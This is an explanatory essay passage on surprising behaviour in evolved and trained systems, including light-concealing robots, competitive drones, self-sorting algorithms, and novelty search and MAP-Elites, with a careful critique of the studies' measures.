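*Deception* here refers to the effect of the light and does not imply a plan. *After 150 years of watching*, an article on the study of animal behaviour, concludes from this experiment that functionally deceptive behaviour may emerge at low levels of complexity. A network of 30 weights that connects sensors directly to wheels and a light cannot work out what another robot believes.

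Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, then studied the competitive arrangement generation by generation. They first forced the robots to flash at random, and this alone made blue light a clue to the food, as Floreano and colleagues had supposed. They then let the use of the light evolve, and measured how much it gave away. For each robot that had not yet reached the food, they ranked four directions by the amount of blue light and recorded how often the food lay in each. If these proportions are p₁ to p₄, the information in the light is

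I = (H_max − H) / H_max, where H = −Σ p ln p

H is the uncertainty about where the food is, and H_max is its value when all four directions are equally likely. I is therefore 0 when the light is no guide to the food and 1 when it is a perfect guide.

Information peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16. That is the value you would get if the brightest direction were the right one 52% of the time and each of the others 16%. Information then fell steeply until generation 46 because the robots used their lights less, especially at the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up there.

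Concealment never became complete, and 11.2% of robots still had their lights on for more than half their time at the food. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to weakening selection pressure. As the light became less informative, robots responded to it less, so lighting up at the food became less of a disadvantage. Eventually selection was only strong enough to balance the random mutations that kept switching lights back on.

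Reducing the mutation rate a hundredfold for the second half of the experiment made robots light up less at the food, but their lights revealed its location just as well because more robots were now finding it.

Lehman and colleagues add that some robots kept their lights on after finding food but drove behind the food source, which hid the light from the others. They cite a personal communication for this, so the evidence is weaker than for the dimmed lights, which Mitri and colleagues measured over 20 runs.

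### Racing drones

Floreano and colleagues ran the competition in a simulator and then put the evolved controllers into real robots, which behaved as they had in simulation. Recent work on robots mostly follows the same pattern, with much faster machines. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained two simulated drones to race through a series of gates and then ran the controllers on real drones weighing 32 grams.

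A drone received a reward of 10 for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for finishing a lap in the lead, with small penalties for crashing and for turning sharply. The reward had no term for speed, overtaking or blocking. Drone researchers more often reward progress towards the next gate, which works well on an open track. On tracks with obstacles, drones trained this way never completed a lap, because getting round an obstacle meant moving away from the gate, which the reward discouraged.

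The drones trained by competition won 91% of their simulated races on average. To isolate the effect of the opponent, Pasumarti and colleagues also trained a drone alone with the same reward. It completed 98% of its runs on the simpler obstacle track but none on the harder one. The drones trained against each other learned to get round the obstacles on the harder track, so competition seems to have made the difference there.

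The competing drones also adjusted to each other. When the opponent had crashed, a drone flew more cautiously and passed the final gate at 5.4 metres per second instead of 8.3. In one physical race, the leading drone took a wide path into a gate and forced its rival into the frame. The researchers had used competition partly because they hoped it would produce tactics such as blocking. But the reward penalised a drone only for its own crashes and contacts, so nothing discouraged it from making its rival crash.

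Skill against a familiar opponent did not always carry over to unfamiliar ones. The competitive drone drew all three physical races against a drone that consistently lost to its other opponents, crashing twice while clearly ahead and once at the start, when both rushed for the same gate. Pasumarti and colleagues think the weaker drone flew in ways the competitive drone had not encountered in training. Three races are too few to estimate reliably how often this would happen.

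### Strategies that go in circles

Agents that compete with each other do not always improve. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always counters the opponent's last move can go from rock to paper to scissors and back without getting any better. Agents in training can cycle in the same way, and may also forget how to beat strategies that their opponent has stopped using.

Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, report both problems in drones that learn to chase and escape from each other. They trained each new policy against a collection of earlier opponents instead of only the latest one. These drones did better overall and could still cope with older strategies. The researchers also flew two of them in 42 physical trials.

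Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgilePE*, got a different result in a similar game, where each drone had a limited field of view. Given the same amount of experience, training against the current opponent produced better average results for both pursuer and evader than two methods that drew on past opponents. The drones also learned to approach from the side. It remains unclear when a designer needs to keep old opponents, but it probably depends on how closely the game resembles rock-paper-scissors.

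### Boxing with a fixed list of moves

Humanoid robots pose a further problem because they have to keep their balance before they can compete. According to *RoboStriker* (2026), which describes a system for robot boxing, even a small change in the opponent's behaviour can upset a humanoid's balance and make training collapse.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *X-Box*, deal with this by separating movement from strategy. They first train a controller to imitate recorded human motion, then freeze it. They then use competition to train a second policy, which picks from 17 commands: six punches, four dodges, four steps, two turns and standing idle. Its reward is also more detailed than Baker and colleagues' plus or minus 1, with separate terms for facing the opponent, closing in, landing punches and varying the commands.

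X-Box won 97.6% of 16,384 simulated bouts against RoboStriker, but almost all of its wins came from the opponent falling over or leaving the arena. Only about 0.01% of the bouts were wins on points. The high win rate therefore reflects balance more than boxing strategy. A fairer test of strategy used an opponent with the same movement controller but a different method of learning from competition. X-Box won 63.6% of those bouts, mostly on points.

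Liu and colleagues also staged 18 bouts between physical robots, and no robot fell. The robots running X-Box stood idle about half the time, compared with roughly a third in simulation, because the controller stopped them whenever the tracking system lost their position.

The fixed commands make the robots steadier but, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, also limit the variety of movement. Competition can only find new orders for the punches and dodges already on the list. The seekers in hide-and-seek had more basic actions, such as pushing and grabbing, which they could combine into box surfing, a strategy nobody had thought of.

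## Behaviour that the measure of success does not record

In the hide-and-seek experiment, the hiders' average reward fell when the seekers learned to ride boxes into the forts. It would also have fallen if the hiders had become worse at building, so somebody had to watch the games to find out which had happened.

Many different behaviours can earn the same result on any single score, and some don't affect the score at all. Suppose a delivery robot earns points only for parcels that arrive on time. If it scrapes the wall at every corner but is never late, someone who reads only the scores won't find out. They will also miss a useful habit, such as keeping to one side of the corridor so that people can pass.

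Averaging hides even more behaviour. If 19 simulated robots each walk 5 metres and a twentieth rolls 9 metres, the average is 5.2 metres, which looks like a slightly better walk.

### Surprises that stay out of papers

Researchers who notice odd behaviour may leave it out of their publications. According to Lehman and colleagues, people who study digital evolution usually treat a surprise as an obstacle. They fix the bug or change the experiment, and a strange one-off result becomes one data point among many. Most of the surprises have never been published, but researchers share them in the laboratory and at conferences, often as comic relief during a talk.

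Lehman and colleagues give two reasons why researchers tend to leave surprises out of their papers. A surprise often means that the experiment failed to answer its question, because evolution exploited a bug or improved a feature that nobody cared about. Surprise is also subjective, so it fits badly into the impersonal style of a scientific paper. They add that field biologists also describe their astonishment more often to journalists than in academic journals.

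This argument rests on the experience of people in the field, since nobody has counted the surprises that went unpublished. But it is plausible, and one call to mailing lists brought in dozens of stories. Repairing the score without reporting the surprise is often reasonable, because somebody who needs a jumping robot has to get on with the work. But the next researcher to write the same score gets no warning, and readers who see only the repaired experiments will think that scores work better than they do.

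### Numbers that sort themselves

Even very familiar programs might do things that nobody has looked for. *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (Zhang, Goldstein and Levin, 2024) makes this claim about sorting algorithms, the short programs for putting a list of numbers in order that computer science students learn. Levin is a biologist who studies morphogenesis, the process by which cells build bodies. He and his colleagues chose sorting as a very simple model of it because a tadpole's organs also have to end up in a fixed order from head to tail.

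A sorting program normally has one controller, which can inspect the whole list and move any number. Zhang and colleagues instead gave every number its own copy of a rule and let all of them act in parallel. They call each number a cell. They adapted three well-known algorithms:

- A bubble-sort cell compares itself with its two neighbours. It swaps with the left one if its own number is smaller, or with the right one if its own number is larger.
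- An insertion-sort cell can swap only with its left neighbour. It does so if its own number is smaller and all the cells to its left are already in order.
- A selection-sort cell has a target position, which is at first the far left of the list. If the cell in that position holds a larger number, the two swap places, however far apart they are. Otherwise the target moves one place to the right.

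The researchers also made some cells faulty. A "movable" frozen cell never starts a swap, but other cells can still swap with it. An "immovable" one stays where it is. Finally, they built mixed lists by randomly assigning different algorithms to the cells. No cell had information about which algorithm it or its neighbours were following.

The results for lists without frozen cells were unremarkable by the usual measure, which is whether the list ends up in order. All the mixtures sorted completely. Over 100 runs with 100 numbers each, bubble sort averaged about 2,449 swaps, insertion sort 2,483, and a mixture of the two 2,476.

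These three figures are so close because both algorithms correct exactly one out-of-order pair with each swap, so they need as many swaps as there are such pairs. Swapping two neighbours doesn't change their order relative to any other number. A list of 100 numbers contains 4,950 pairs, and in a random list half of them, or 2,475, are out of order on average. Selection sort took only 1,096 swaps because a swap between distant cells can correct many pairs at once.

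Whether the self-sorting or the conventional version is more efficient depends on what one counts. The self-sorting versions of bubble and insertion sort used about as many swaps as the conventional programs. But when Zhang and colleagues counted comparisons as well, the conventional bubble sort needed about one and a half times as many steps as the self-sorting one, and the conventional insertion sort about twice as many. When some cells were frozen, all three self-sorting versions ended with fewer errors than the conventional ones.

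### Clustering by algorithm

The researchers then measured how often neighbouring cells followed the same algorithm, which does not affect whether the list gets sorted. In a mixture of two algorithms, this share was about 0.5 at the start because the algorithms were assigned at random. It rose during sorting, then returned to about 0.5 once the cells were in numerical order, because a cell's number was unrelated to its algorithm.

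For comparison, the researchers ran lists whose cells carried two different labels but all followed the same algorithm. The share of matching neighbours peaked as follows:

| Mixture | Peak with two algorithms | Peak in the control | Difference, out of 99 neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 | about 7 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 | about 4 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 | about 12 |

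The controls probably peaked well above 0.5 because a peak is the highest of many readings. With random labels on 99 neighbouring pairs, the share typically varies by about 0.05 in either direction, so it will sometimes reach 0.6 by chance as the cells keep changing places. The fair comparison is therefore with the control's peak, not with 0.5. The differences from the control are too consistent over 100 runs to be due to chance, but they are a good deal smaller than the difference between 0.5 and 0.72.

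According to the caption of the paper's graph, the control stays near 50% and the mixed lists peak at 60%. These figures may be averages over all the runs, which would be smoother than any single run. If so, the effect is about 10 percentage points, which is still modest.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that some algorithms move cells into place faster than others. For example, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 might all start near the right-hand end of the list, with the 1 and the 3 following selection sort and the 2 following bubble sort. The 1 jumps to the first position and the 3 to the second, so the two selection-sort cells are neighbours. The 2 moves one place at a time, so it arrives later and separates them.

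To test this explanation, the researchers used lists made up of ten copies of each number from 1 to 10. In these lists, the slower cells don't have to separate the faster ones. For instance, if five of the 1s follow selection sort, they can reach the left-hand end first, and the 1s that follow bubble sort can line up behind them. Cells never swap with equal numbers, so the cluster can last.

The clustering lasted in both mixtures that included selection sort, the fast algorithm. In the mixture of bubble and insertion sort, which are about equally fast, it peaked only 13% of the way through the run. This is good evidence that differences in speed explain the clustering. Zhang and colleagues accept that speed can account for it, but they still describe the cells as acting as though they had a strong affinity for their own kind.

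In Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Discussion with David Spivak 1*, Levin tells Spivak, a mathematician, that the cells "clump way more" when the list contains repeated numbers. The published peaks in clustering don't support this. With repeats they were 0.69, 0.63 and 0.71 for the three mixtures in the table, compared with 0.72, 0.65 and 0.69 without. Repeats made the clusters last longer but hardly changed how large they became.

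In another experiment, one kind of cell sorted upwards and the other downwards. No list became fully sorted. The three mixtures started at about 50% in upward order and settled at 43%, 74% and 38%. Bubble sort prevailed over the other two, and selection sort over insertion sort. Some clustering remained at the end, presumably because the cells never had to line up in a single numerical order.

### A step backwards, or forwards

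The paper's other main claim concerns what Zhang and colleagues call delayed gratification, which means moving away from a goal for a while to get closer to it later. They take the idea from the psychologist William James. Two magnets on either side of a piece of wood will keep pressing against it, but a person who wants to reach someone behind a wall will walk round it, even if that means moving away at first.

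To look for backtracking in sorting, Zhang and colleagues tracked how well ordered the list was after each step, counting an error wherever a number was smaller than the one before it. When the order got worse and then improved, they divided the improvement by the preceding loss. For bubble sort, this ratio averaged 0.24 with no frozen cells, 0.29 with one, 0.32 with two and 0.37 with three. For insertion sort it rose only from 1.10 to 1.19, and for selection sort there was no clear trend. They argue that a program that merely wandered would not backtrack more with more obstacles, so the backtracking must be a response to them.

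The index has two problems. It was already 0.24 when no number was broken, although Levin tells Spivak that the order normally improves steadily and gets worse only when a number is broken. It is also the ratio of an improvement to the loss before it, so it can rise while the program backtracks less. An improvement of 4 points gives an index of 2 after a loss of 2, but 4 after a loss of 1.

A more basic problem is the choice of what to count as an error. The following example does not come from the paper. Take the list 3 4 1 2, and let the 4 and the 1 swap, as the bubble-sort rule requires:

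| | Before: 3 4 1 2 | After: 3 1 4 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring pairs out of order | 1 (4 and 1) | 2 (3 and 1, 4 and 2) |
| All pairs out of order | 4 | 3 |

The swap has taken the list further from its goal if we count only neighbouring pairs that are out of order, as Zhang and colleagues do, but closer if we count all pairs that are out of order. Both counts are reasonable, and both reach zero only when the list is sorted.

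The example generalises, because a swap between out-of-order neighbours always corrects exactly one pair and so lowers the count of all out-of-order pairs by one. Frozen cells don't change this, since they can prevent a swap but cannot cause a wrong one. As long as the program follows the published rules for bubble and insertion sort, it never moves away from the goal on this measure, however many cells are broken. The numbers from 0.24 to 0.37 measure the rises and falls in the neighbour count, and whether these amount to delayed gratification depends on which count is used.

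Bubble sort also probably does not go round obstacles at all. Its cells swap only with their neighbours, so no number can get past an immovable frozen cell. The frozen cell divides the list into two parts, and each part sorts itself separately. The largest number on the left is then usually bigger than the frozen number, and the smallest on the right is usually smaller, which gives two errors. Sometimes one of these errors is missing, so the average should be 1.90, close to the 1.91 that Zhang and colleagues report.

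If the frozen cell is in the middle, many numbers get stuck on the wrong side of it, and just over half of the pairs that were out of order at the start, neighbouring or not, are still out of order at the end. The researchers' measure of success does not reflect this failure because it counts only errors between neighbours. There are two such errors among 99 neighbouring pairs, which looks like near-perfect sorting.

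Zhang and colleagues found no errors with a single movable frozen cell. Either of its neighbours can start the swap it fails to start, so again the program needs no detour.

The idea of a detour makes more sense for selection-sort cells, because they can jump over a frozen cell. In the paper's illustration, a cell holding a 3 cannot take the third position because of a frozen cell, so it takes the fourth. This makes the order worse until two other cells swap. Yet selection sort is the algorithm for which the index had no clear relation to the number of frozen cells.

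### The case for testing simple programs

Levin has a reason for this kind of experiment that does not depend on the backtracking. When biologists find that living cells can do something unexpected, someone can always suggest that evolution designed an undiscovered mechanism to do it. A sorting rule is only a few lines long, so it cannot contain an undiscovered mechanism. If it still does something surprising, people have to experiment even on systems whose rules they know completely.

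Zhang and colleagues say that there is "no magic here" and that everything the cells do follows from the rules. But they argue that people who built a system, or who understand its parts, tend to assume too readily that they know everything it can do. The clustering supports this argument. It is easy to explain afterwards, but finding it required looking at which cells were next to each other, and testing whether the list was sorted would have given no reason to do that.

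The researchers also admit that they looked for only one such pattern in the mixed lists and may have missed others. Levin tells Spivak that clustering was "the first dumb thing" he thought of, and that his laboratory is developing tools to find patterns people would not think to look for. Systematic surveys of what a robot swarm can do have a similar purpose.

Levin also wants to call the clustering a goal, though a very minimal one. Following James, he defines a goal as a state that a system has some ability to return to when something pushes it away. He counts even water running downhill as the lowest form of goal-directed activity. He thinks this is useful because engineers should know what else a system will do without being made to. The engineer of a roller coaster, for example, has to haul the car up the hill but can let it come down by itself. Zhang and colleagues accept that people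 can see too much agency in a system, which wastes effort, or too little, which means missing what the system could do.

Levin thinks such language is justified only if it leads to something new that people can do or predict. The sorting paper predicts that if biologists mix stem cells from two species of flatworm in one body, the tissue should form islands, each with the character of one species, even if the cells have no special means of recognising their own kind. This could be tested, but a positive result would not show that the cells had a goal, because cells that move or divide at different speeds might also form islands.

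### Objections and attempts to repeat the work

Some critics think the sorting experiments produced surprising results because the program had been changed. Hall (2026) discussed the experiments critically in *Ep 259* of the podcast *ToKCast*, and vladiim posted *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?* on an online forum in the same month. vladiim objects that once each number acts for itself, the program is no longer the classical algorithm. It is a model of many interacting agents, and researchers have known for decades that such models produce unexpected patterns. The standard example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life (1970), in which simple rules for the squares of a grid produce shapes that travel and multiply.

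This is a fair objection to the claim that bubble sort had clustered unnoticed for decades, because a conventional bubble sort has no mixture of cells that could cluster. The objection does not apply to the backtracking, which Zhang and colleagues also found in the conventional programs. vladiim adds that "of course" agents with different strategies will separate. But that is easier to say in hindsight, and a general expectation of patterns would not have been enough to predict which mixture would cluster most.

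Others have informally rebuilt parts of the experiment. *Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, a web page with no connection to Levin's group, lets visitors watch versions of the frozen-cell and mixed-list experiments. *Context Completes the Rule* (2025), a programming notebook, repeats the basic result that a list of 20 numbers can sort itself without a controller. It also includes a version with "noise", in which each correct swap has a 15% chance of being skipped. Skipping a swap cannot put any pair out of order, so this noise only slows the sorting. The notebook measures neither clustering nor backtracking, so it does not test the paper's more surprising claims.

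### Whether the goal is in the system or the description

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue on philosophical grounds that nobody can measure objectively whether a system is directed towards a goal. They focus mainly on AI agents, and one of the measures they criticise is by MacDermott and colleagues. On that measure, a mouse in a maze has the goal of reaching some cheese to the extent that we can predict its movements by assuming it chooses the best route there.

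Rajcic and Søgaard reply that the answer depends on how the researcher models the situation. Suppose a black hole replaces the cheese in the maze, and the mouse will fall into it whichever way it turns. Every path is then a best route to the black hole, so a mouse that wanders at random is indistinguishable from one that is trying to get there. Whether the mouse counts as seeking the black hole depends on how the researcher formalises its choices.

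They also point out that a goal can be described more or less specifically. The mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. As with the CoinRun agent, its behaviour may fit more than one of these descriptions. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a model fits a system, but not whether the system really has the goal.

We can describe the goal of bubble sort as a list with no neighbouring pair out of order, or as a list with no pair out of order at all. The same lists satisfy both descriptions, so we cannot tell from the end result which is the "real" goal. But whether the swap of 4 and 1 was a step backwards depends on which description we choose.

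The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave Levin a similar answer on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast, in *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*. Friston is known for a theory that describes living things as minimising a quantity related to surprise. Levin asked whether cells might cluster because neighbours that follow the same algorithm are more predictable. Friston thought the clustering could be described that way, and that doing so might be useful. But he called his own view "deflationary", because the purpose appears only in people's descriptions of the system and plays no part in making it work. He also suggested that each algorithm may be minimising a different quantity, in which case a list that mixes algorithms would have no single goal.

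The clustering itself is an objective result, since anyone who runs the program can count how many neighbours match. Levin's definition of a goal is also more testable than the objection implies, because it requires the system to return to a state after a disturbance. In their conversation, Spivak asked whether the clusters would form again if someone moved a few cells out of them. Zhang and colleagues do not report testing this.

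Judging by the rules, the clusters would not come back in a finished list with repeated numbers. If someone shuffled the ten 5s among themselves, the list would still be in order, and no rule makes a cell swap with an equal number. Clusters might still re-form in a list that never finished sorting. Friston proposed adding noise to the numbers to keep the list in motion, then watching what happens to the clusters. Researchers could also slow down the selection-sort cells until they took as long as the others to reach their places. If the difference in speed fully explains the clustering, most of it should disappear.

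## Searching for new behaviour instead of a goal

Novelty search, an evolutionary algorithm that selects for behaviour unlike any seen before, began with a picture of a car. In 2007 the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley was breeding images on Picbreeder, a website he had set up with his students. Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* describes how the site showed users 15 similar images, let them click on the most interesting one, and then showed a new set of variations on it. Stanley had picked an image that looked like an alien's face, hoping for more alien faces, but the eyes moved down until they looked like wheels, and the image soon became a car.

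Stanley got the idea for the algorithm from this surprise, according to a paper he wrote with Lehman and other colleagues. Someone trying to breed a car would have had no reason to choose the alien.

### Images that could not be evolved on purpose

Each Picbreeder image comes from a small neural network that takes a pixel's position and returns its brightness and colour. The networks start simple. Mutations change the strengths of their connections and sometimes add new connections or neurons. Users can publish an image, and other users can breed new images from it.

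In *Novelty-assisted Interactive Evolution Of Control Behaviors*, Woolley (2012) tested whether the same algorithm could find such images when they were the target. He used six published images as targets and replaced the human user with a fitness function that measured how closely each candidate matched the target. He ran the algorithm 20 times per image, with up to 30,000 generations in each run.

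| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

Even the successful results were needlessly complex. The original crescent needed 7 connections, while the re-evolved ones had 26 on average, because the algorithm had built up the likeness piece by piece.

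Woolley's explanation is that an image's ancestors seldom look like it. The skull descended from images that resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, which users had chosen because they liked them. A fitness function that rewards likeness to a skull gives such images low scores. He argues that a more accurate fitness function than his would do worse, since it would penalise the early ancestors more heavily.

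The comparison favours Picbreeder, though. The 74 generations cover only the skull's line of descent and leave out everything else that users bred in the meantime. Nobody had asked those users for a skull, and Woolley admits that even a person would find it virtually impossible to evolve the same one again from scratch. His experiment is good evidence that likeness to the target was a poor guide, but it doesn't show that searching without a target is a good way to get a particular image. Woolley would reply that this is the wrong test, because Picbreeder matters for having kept producing interesting images of some kind.

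Gradient descent can also reach the target. This standard method for training neural networks repeatedly adjusts all the connection strengths in whatever direction reduces the error. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used it to reproduce the skull. So the failure in Woolley's experiment came from combining that target with the kind of search the experiment used.

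When Kumar and colleagues varied single connections in the two skull networks, the Picbreeder network's image changed in a much more orderly way. The trained network had split single features into separate pieces and mixed unrelated ones together. They hypothesise that large AI models have the same flaw. The Picbreeder network also grew from a smaller one, guided by people who liked recognisable pictures, so the lack of a target may not be what made it orderly.

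### When progress looks like failure

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) generalise the lesson of the car. They illustrate it with a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people try to pull their fingers out. To escape, they first have to push their fingers further in. A score that measured how far out the fingers were would therefore reward pulling and penalise the necessary push inwards.

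In deceptive problems like this, steps that raise the score lead away from the solution. For example, a two-legged robot that throws itself forward covers more ground than one that swings its legs in rhythm but falls over on the spot. An algorithm that selects for distance will discard the rhythm, even though walking needs it.

In a companion paper, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) add that the more ambitious a goal is, the less a score is likely to help in finding a way to reach it. Humans look nothing like their flatworm ancestors, so a breeder who selected for likeness to humans would have thrown the flatworms away. They also point out that biological evolution, mathematics and art have produced remarkable things without a single final goal. These comparisons are suggestive, but they don't show how much searching the results took, and evolution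 had billions of years.

Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the score won't reach the goal in a reasonable time. Goal-based search therefore fails on deceptive problems by definition. Only evidence can show whether such problems are common and whether searching for novelty does any better on them.

### How novelty search works

Novelty search changes only the selection rule of an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. The designer first chooses a behaviour characterisation, the list of numbers by which the search decides whether two behaviours are alike. For a robot in a maze, it might be the two coordinates of the place where the robot stops. The algorithm runs each candidate, records these numbers and calculates how sparse the surrounding region is:

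ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the new behaviour, μ₁ to μₖ are the k behaviours closest to it, and dist is the distance between two behaviours. The sparseness ρ is the mean distance from x to these neighbours, which the algorithm looks for in both the current population and a permanent archive. Candidates with high sparseness produce the most offspring. A candidate whose sparseness exceeds a threshold, ρ_min, also enters the archive. The algorithm checks whether any candidate has reached the goal, but only to decide when to stop.

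Suppose k is 3 and three earlier robots stopped at (0, 0), (0, 3) and (4, 0), measured in metres. The goal is at (0, 2), behind walls. Two new robots arrive, and for simplicity we compare them only with the earlier three:

| Robot | Stops at | Distances to earlier robots | Sparseness | Distance to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 3, 4 and 5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1, 2 and 4.1 | 2.4 | 1.0 |

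A goal-based score ranks A below B, which is pressed against the wrong side of a wall. Novelty search reverses the order. If the threshold is 3, A also enters the archive, which lowers the sparseness of nearby stopping points. For a robot that stops at (4, 2), sparseness falls from 3.5 to 2.4.

The archive makes the search less likely to return to places it has already explored, whereas a random walk has no such record and often revisits the same places.

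### Two mazes

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on a simulated robot with six distance sensors and a compass-like sensor for the direction of the goal. They ran the same evolutionary algorithm with three selection rules: one favoured stopping close to the goal, one favoured stopping somewhere new, and one selected at random. The compass worked in all three versions, so the robot could still sense the goal's direction under novelty search, even though selection ignored the goal.

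Both maze maps had dead ends near the goal, but on the hard one the robot had to move much further away from the goal before it could reach it. Each version ran 40 times on each map, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

| Selection rule | Medium map: runs solved | Medium map: average evaluations | Hard map: runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 | 18,274 | 39 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 56,334 | 3 |
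| Random | 21 | – | 4 |

The goal-based score was useful but slow on the medium map, and it did no better than random selection on the hard map. Novelty search solved the hard map in 35,109 evaluations on average, fewer than the goal-based score needed for the medium map.

### Falling in new ways

The second experiment used a simulated robot with two legs and no torso. Its controller received only a ground-contact signal from each foot. Researchers who evolve walking robots usually add aids, such as forcing the legs to move symmetrically, but Lehman and Stanley left these out to make the problem harder. Each robot had 15 simulated seconds. One version of the search selected robots for distance travelled, and the other for taking a new path, recorded as the robot's position at each second.

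Across 50 runs, the best robots from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those selected for distance. The single best robot from novelty search travelled 13.7 metres, and the best one selected for distance travelled 6.8. In more than 40% of the runs that selected for distance, the resulting robot took fewer than four steps, while 80% of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait. At first a robot could score as novel by falling in a new way, but once the search had found the simple ways to fall, a robot had to stay up for longer to do anything new.

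These results are less clear-cut than the maze results. The novelty runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres, so some exceptional walkers raised the average. The novelty measure also recorded the robot's whole path, while the distance score used only its end point. Lehman and Stanley reply that adding the path to the score would have favoured a particular style of walking. That may be true, but the two methods still differed in the information they used as well as in their aim.

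### Empty space and misleading descriptions

Novelty search did well in a closed maze partly because the walls limited the places where a robot could stop. Lehman and Stanley tested this by removing two outer walls from the hard map, so that robots could leave and wander in empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and search with the goal-based score solved it in 2 of 100, which is not significantly different. Outside the maze, a robot could stop somewhere new by heading out at a slightly different angle, without learning anything about getting round walls.

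Novelty search's success also depended on how behaviour was described. In another test on the closed hard map, the researchers described each robot only by its fitness score, which was its distance from the goal. Novelty search then solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. This was still better than selecting for closeness to the goal, which had succeeded three or four times (the paper gives both figures).

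The fitness score was a poor guide for the search because it gave very different places the same value. A robot in a dead end two metres west of the goal gets the same score as one on the correct route two metres east of it. Once many robots have ended up in the dead end, a robot that reaches that point on the correct route no longer counts as new.

The amount of detail recorded about a robot's behaviour made surprisingly little difference. When Lehman and Stanley recorded a robot's position 200 times per run instead of once, performance did not fall significantly, even though the search then had 400 numbers to vary. They also divided the maze into a grid and treated all positions within a square as the same. Even with only 16 squares, the search nearly always succeeded, though it took about three times as long. Each square covers only neighbouring places, so the robots on either side of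 the goal would usually still count as different.

### The description as a specification

The behaviour characterisation is therefore also a specification, because the designer still decides which differences count, even without specifying where the robot should go. In the maze, Lehman and Stanley chose the stopping place because they knew the task was to reach a certain place. Searching a closed maze for new stopping places amounts to an instruction to cover the maze, which contains the goal.

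*Agent Spaces* (2021) states more generally that the exploration, the variety it produces and the reward at the end all depend on the beliefs of whoever defines behaviour. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) says the most challenging aspect of the method is describing behaviours so that they can be compared.

*Quality Diversity* (2016) offers a way to judge in advance whether a description of behaviour is well aligned with the goal, meaning that searching for new behaviour also tends to improve performance. Alignment is more likely if each behaviour goes with a narrow range of scores and similar behaviours have similar best scores. A robot's stopping place in a maze meets both conditions. The number of turns it makes probably meets neither, because robots that turn equally often can end up anywhere.

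A description of behaviour, like a score, does not show what it leaves out, so selecting for novelty reveals unexpected behaviour only along the dimensions someone has chosen to measure.

### The best of every kind

Novelty search also does not reward improving a behaviour once it has been found. A robot that staggers to a new place scores as well as one that walks there smoothly. Quality-diversity algorithms address this by looking for many kinds of behaviour and the best example of each. The best known is MAP-Elites, which *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes in full.

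The designer chooses a performance measure, such as a robot's speed, and a few features of interest, such as its height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges gives a grid, with cells such as "tall and light" or "short and heavy". The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It generates some random robots, measures them and puts each in its cell. If two robots belong in the same cell, it keeps the faster one.
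2. It picks a filled cell at random and makes a mutated copy of the robot there.
3. It measures the copy's speed, height and weight, which may place it in a different cell from its parent.
4. If that cell is empty, or holds a slower robot, the copy takes the place. Otherwise the algorithm discards it. It then returns to step 2.

A robot competes only with others of similar height and weight. A short, heavy robot that moves at 0.1 metres per second can keep its place even if a tall, light one moves at 0.5. The short robot may also have tall, light offspring that beat the current tall, light robot. Mouret and Clune think such detours help the algorithm get past dead ends, and they report that it often finds a better overall solution than searches that look only for the best. They published the paper as an early draft with preliminary data, so that claim is less certain than their description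 of the algorithm.

The finished grid can also preserve a rare behaviour that an average would hide, provided the designer has chosen a feature that distinguishes it. Some cells may stay empty, either because no robot could fit them or because the search has failed to find one that does, and the grid alone doesn't show which.

### A walk on its elbows

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. They described each gait by the proportion of time that each foot touched the ground, and looked for the fastest gait for each combination of proportions. Each proportion could take five values from 0 to 1, giving 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. In simulation, the algorithm found gaits for about 13,000 of them.

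One cell was for gaits in which no foot ever touched the ground. The researchers assumed it would stay empty, but the algorithm filled it. The video showed that the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows with its feet in the air. According to Lehman and colleagues, the simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second, so the robot's starting position did not count against it.

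The gait met the specification exactly, because the designers had measured contact by the feet and not by the legs. Robots find similar loopholes in badly written scores. But nobody was relying on this robot to keep its feet down, so the loophole did no harm and revealed something the body could do. A search for the single fastest gait would probably have discarded this one.

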